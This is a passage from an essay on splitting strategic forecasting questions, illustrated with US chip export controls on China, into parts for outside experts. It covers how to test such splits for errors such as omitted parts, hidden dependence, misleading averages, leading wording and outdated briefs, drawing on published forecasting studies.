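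Lists of alternative routes can cause the same error in reverse, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes. Suppose the rival has five independent ways to get round the controls, each with a true chance of 5%. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If the outsiders avoid extreme numbers and estimate 15% for each, the combined chance becomes 56%, and the coordinator will conclude that the controls will probably fail.

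### Eight errors and their symptoms

The table lists the errors that a coordinator is most likely to meet, with a way to test for each.

| Error | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A part is missing | "Other" gets a few percent, and nobody can say what it contains | Have a second coordinator split the question independently |
| A proxy drifts from its target | Two proxies for the same thing move in opposite directions | Ask people who follow the target itself whether it has changed |
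| The coordinator ignores dependence | Different panels give the same reason for their answers | Ask about some joint outcomes |
| The wording reveals the wanted answer | Answers lean towards the coordinator's view | Have the outsiders restate the purpose |
| A correct answer changes no decision | The highest and lowest plausible answers lead to the same recommendation | Try out invented answers before asking anyone |
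| A slip passes down a chain | Everybody quotes a figure and nobody can derive it | Include a part whose answer is known |
| Events overtake the question | The brief describes rules that have since changed | Show the outsiders the recombined answer and its assumptions |
| Averaging misstates a group's view | The group's average answers don't fit together | Work out each person's result before averaging |

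When Armstrong and colleagues published their study, a typing error changed the number of postcards in the contest from 66.5 million to 66.5 billion. They missed it in proofreading, and other papers later cited the figure without questioning it. Greater Philadelphia had roughly five million people, so 66.5 billion would have meant about 13,000 handwritten postcards from every resident. A rough split like this is a good way to catch an error, even when it would be a poor way to estimate the number.

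MacGregor and Armstrong reported that error in 1994, but their list of true answers seems to contain another. It gives 4,004 American bank failures for 1993. Only a few dozen banks failed that year, but about 4,000 failed in 1933, during the Depression. If the participants' questionnaire also said 1993, their scores on that question are meaningless.

Averaging errors are harder to see because every number may be correct. To illustrate how worried experts would react to certain events, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the group's average estimate of extinction risk, 17%, by the average factor by which the experts would change their estimates. They used averages because different experts had answered different questions. They warn in a footnote that the results don't match the scores they calculated person by person, and that the two can "tell a quite different story".

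Suppose one expert puts the risk at 1% and would raise it to 10% after some event, while another puts it at 33% and wouldn't change it. Their average estimate is 17%, and the average factor by which they would multiply their estimates is (10 + 1) ÷ 2 = 5.5. Multiplying these two averages gives a risk of 94% after the event, but the average of their new estimates is 21.5%. A minister who saw only the 94% figure would think the experts considered disaster almost certain.

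A question can also go out of date while someone is working on it. An expert who began in October 2026 to study how China would respond to five more years of controls could have assumed that Chinese companies would go on renting large numbers of advanced chips abroad. On November 16 the United States banned this. The expert's answer might have been right for the question in the brief, but the government was no longer deciding about those controls.

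### Asking the whole question as well

Before sending out any parts, the coordinator can ask a few well-informed people to answer the whole question and briefly explain why. The coordinator sets these answers aside, combines the outsiders' answers by a rule chosen in advance, and compares the result with the earlier answers. If the gap is large, the coordinator goes through the parts to find the cause.

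Suppose the chip controls succeed only if five things happen, and the coordinator will keep the controls if the chance of success is at least 0.5. Panels of outsiders estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones happen. An adviser who knows the whole subject has already put the chance of success at about 0.5 and now estimates the same five probabilities. The figures are invented.

| Requirement | Panels | Adviser |
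|---|---|---|
| Home production stays low | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Smuggling stays low | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Few chips are available to rent abroad | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Allies keep their own controls | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Legal sales stay small | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| **All five** | **0.29** | **0.51** |

They agree about home production, so they disagree about the other four requirements. The adviser explains that if home production is still low after five years, the controls on chipmaking machines must have worked. That would suggest strict enforcement and cooperative allies, which would also make the other requirements more likely. The panels had been told to assume low production but hadn't thought about what would have caused it.

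The coordinator then describes that world in a paragraph and asks the panels again. If their estimates rise a lot, the first ones were probably too low for the reason Yudkowsky gave. If the smuggling panel instead stays at 0.75 and cites court cases the adviser hasn't read, the adviser was probably overconfident. The gap helps the coordinator find possible errors, but it doesn't settle whose estimate is wrong.

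MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a more mechanical version for estimating quantities. Several people answer each way, whole and in parts, and the coordinator uses whichever method produces less disagreement. They called their evidence for this limited, and agreement can be misleading. In the hidden-profile experiments, most students agreed on the wrong candidate because they had all read the same facts.

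People who have two estimates also tend to settle on a value between them, according to a 1991 experiment that MacGregor and Armstrong cite. Here that would give about 0.40 and hide the disagreement the test was meant to find. Researchers have often compared the accuracy of whole and split answers, but none of the experiments above checked whether a large gap between the two is a reliable sign of a mistake.

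### Having two people split the question

To test a split, the coordinator gives the strategic question to someone who hasn't seen that split. That person writes their own subquestions and their own rule for combining the answers, and the two then compare lists.

The first split of the chip question had five parts: home production, smuggling, the effect on research, the rival's response and the acceptable risk. A second coordinator might also list the first three, but have legal sales, chips rented abroad and the cost to the leading country's own chip industry instead of the last two.

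The comparison shows that the first list omitted legal sales, which could matter as much as domestic production. If China bought the million H200s that the Institute for Progress thought the rules could permit, it would gain roughly the rated computing power of a million H100s, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

When two people separately list the parts of a question, capture-recapture, a method used to estimate fish populations, gives a rough idea of how many parts both missed. If one lists five parts and the other six, with three in common, the estimate is 5 × 6 ÷ 3 = 10 parts in total. The two lists contain eight different parts, so perhaps two are still missing. The true total is probably higher, because people who read the same newspapers tend to overlook the same things. The estimate also depends on how finely each person divides the subject, but it is a useful warning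 against treating the combined list as complete.

Researchers have tested whose split gives better answers, but not whether comparing two splits reveals a missing part. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students split two problems for themselves and gave another 11 a ready-made split. The students who made their own splits did worse on both problems, but the differences could easily have been due to chance. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between splits people made themselves and splits the researchers supplied.

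Organisations informally check estimates by making them in two ways. Epoch AI estimated smuggling from both the export side and the resale side, and got fairly similar numbers. Such agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the two methods use different evidence.

### Joint outcomes and known answers

To check for dependence, the coordinator picks two parts that probably share a cause, such as home production and smuggling, and asks one group for the probabilities of all four combinations of high and low, which must add up to 100%. If the group's probability that both are low is much higher than the product of the separate probabilities, the coordinator shouldn't multiply the separate answers. This check takes little extra work, because once the separate probabilities are fixed, one more number determines all four combinations.

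People can rate combinations of events, at least on a small scale, as forecasters did for McCaslin and colleagues. It will take years to learn how good those ratings were. The experiments with business students suggest that people can give useful conditional probabilities, but those experiments covered general knowledge, not the future.

The coordinator can test the outsiders or their methods by adding a subquestion with a known answer, worded like the others. MacGregor and Armstrong did this by accident when some of their split questions asked for the population of the United States, which they assumed people would know. The typical answer was wrong by a factor of almost two in the question about immigrants and 1.4 in the one about banks. They noted that in practice a forecaster could just use the real figure.

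For chip controls, the coordinator could test a contractor by asking for the value of the servers that China imported from Malaysia in 2024–25. A contractor who reports Malaysia's figure of $0.6 billion instead of China's $3.8 billion has used the wrong country's records, and one who reports $38 billion has probably misplaced a decimal point. A contractor who passes could still get the smuggling estimate wrong, because customs records may miss the best-hidden shipments.

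A coordinator can also test a chain with known answers. Programmers often run new code on a small case that they can work out by hand. In Relay, that might have exposed the error that went uncorrected through 41 players. A coordinator could put one well-established fact into the first step of a chain and check that it reaches the final report unchanged. The mock intelligence cases with crowd workers came close to this, since the researchers knew which facts mattered and could see where each one disappeared. But they looked for errors afterwards, so the workers had no chance to correct them.

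### Going back to the outsiders

After an outsider has recorded an answer, the coordinator can ask what they think the answer is for and which answer they think the coordinator hopes to get. These questions have to come afterwards because they encourage people to guess.

Suppose a coordinator asks one contractor "How badly is smuggling undermining the controls?" and another "How many restricted chips reached China illegally in 2025?" The first contractor can probably guess that the coordinator suspects the controls are failing. If most people who saw a question can name the answer the coordinator hopes for, the coordinator should reword it and ask new people. If they misunderstand the question's purpose, the coordinator should check the definitions. For example, a contractor who thought the figure was for a market report might have counted chips when the coordinator needed computing power.

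This test is only a proposal, and it can't show that a leaked purpose changed anyone's answer, since a person may guess what the coordinator wants and ignore it.

The last test is to show outsiders how the coordinator used their work. Each outsider sees the recombined answer, the sentence that relies on their part, and the assumptions behind the answer. They then say whether the coordinator misread their part or anything has changed since they did it. For example, an analyst who estimated past smuggling might find that the coordinator used the figure as a forecast for the next five years. If the conclusion is secret, the coordinator can show only the sentence and its assumptions.

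The closest method researchers have tested is Delphi, which also gave experts a reason to move towards the majority. To avoid that pressure, the coordinator should ask each outsider only whether their part was used correctly, not whether they agree with the conclusion. The expert on China's response who began work in October would then see that the recommendation still assumed large-scale renting, and could point out that the United States had banned it.
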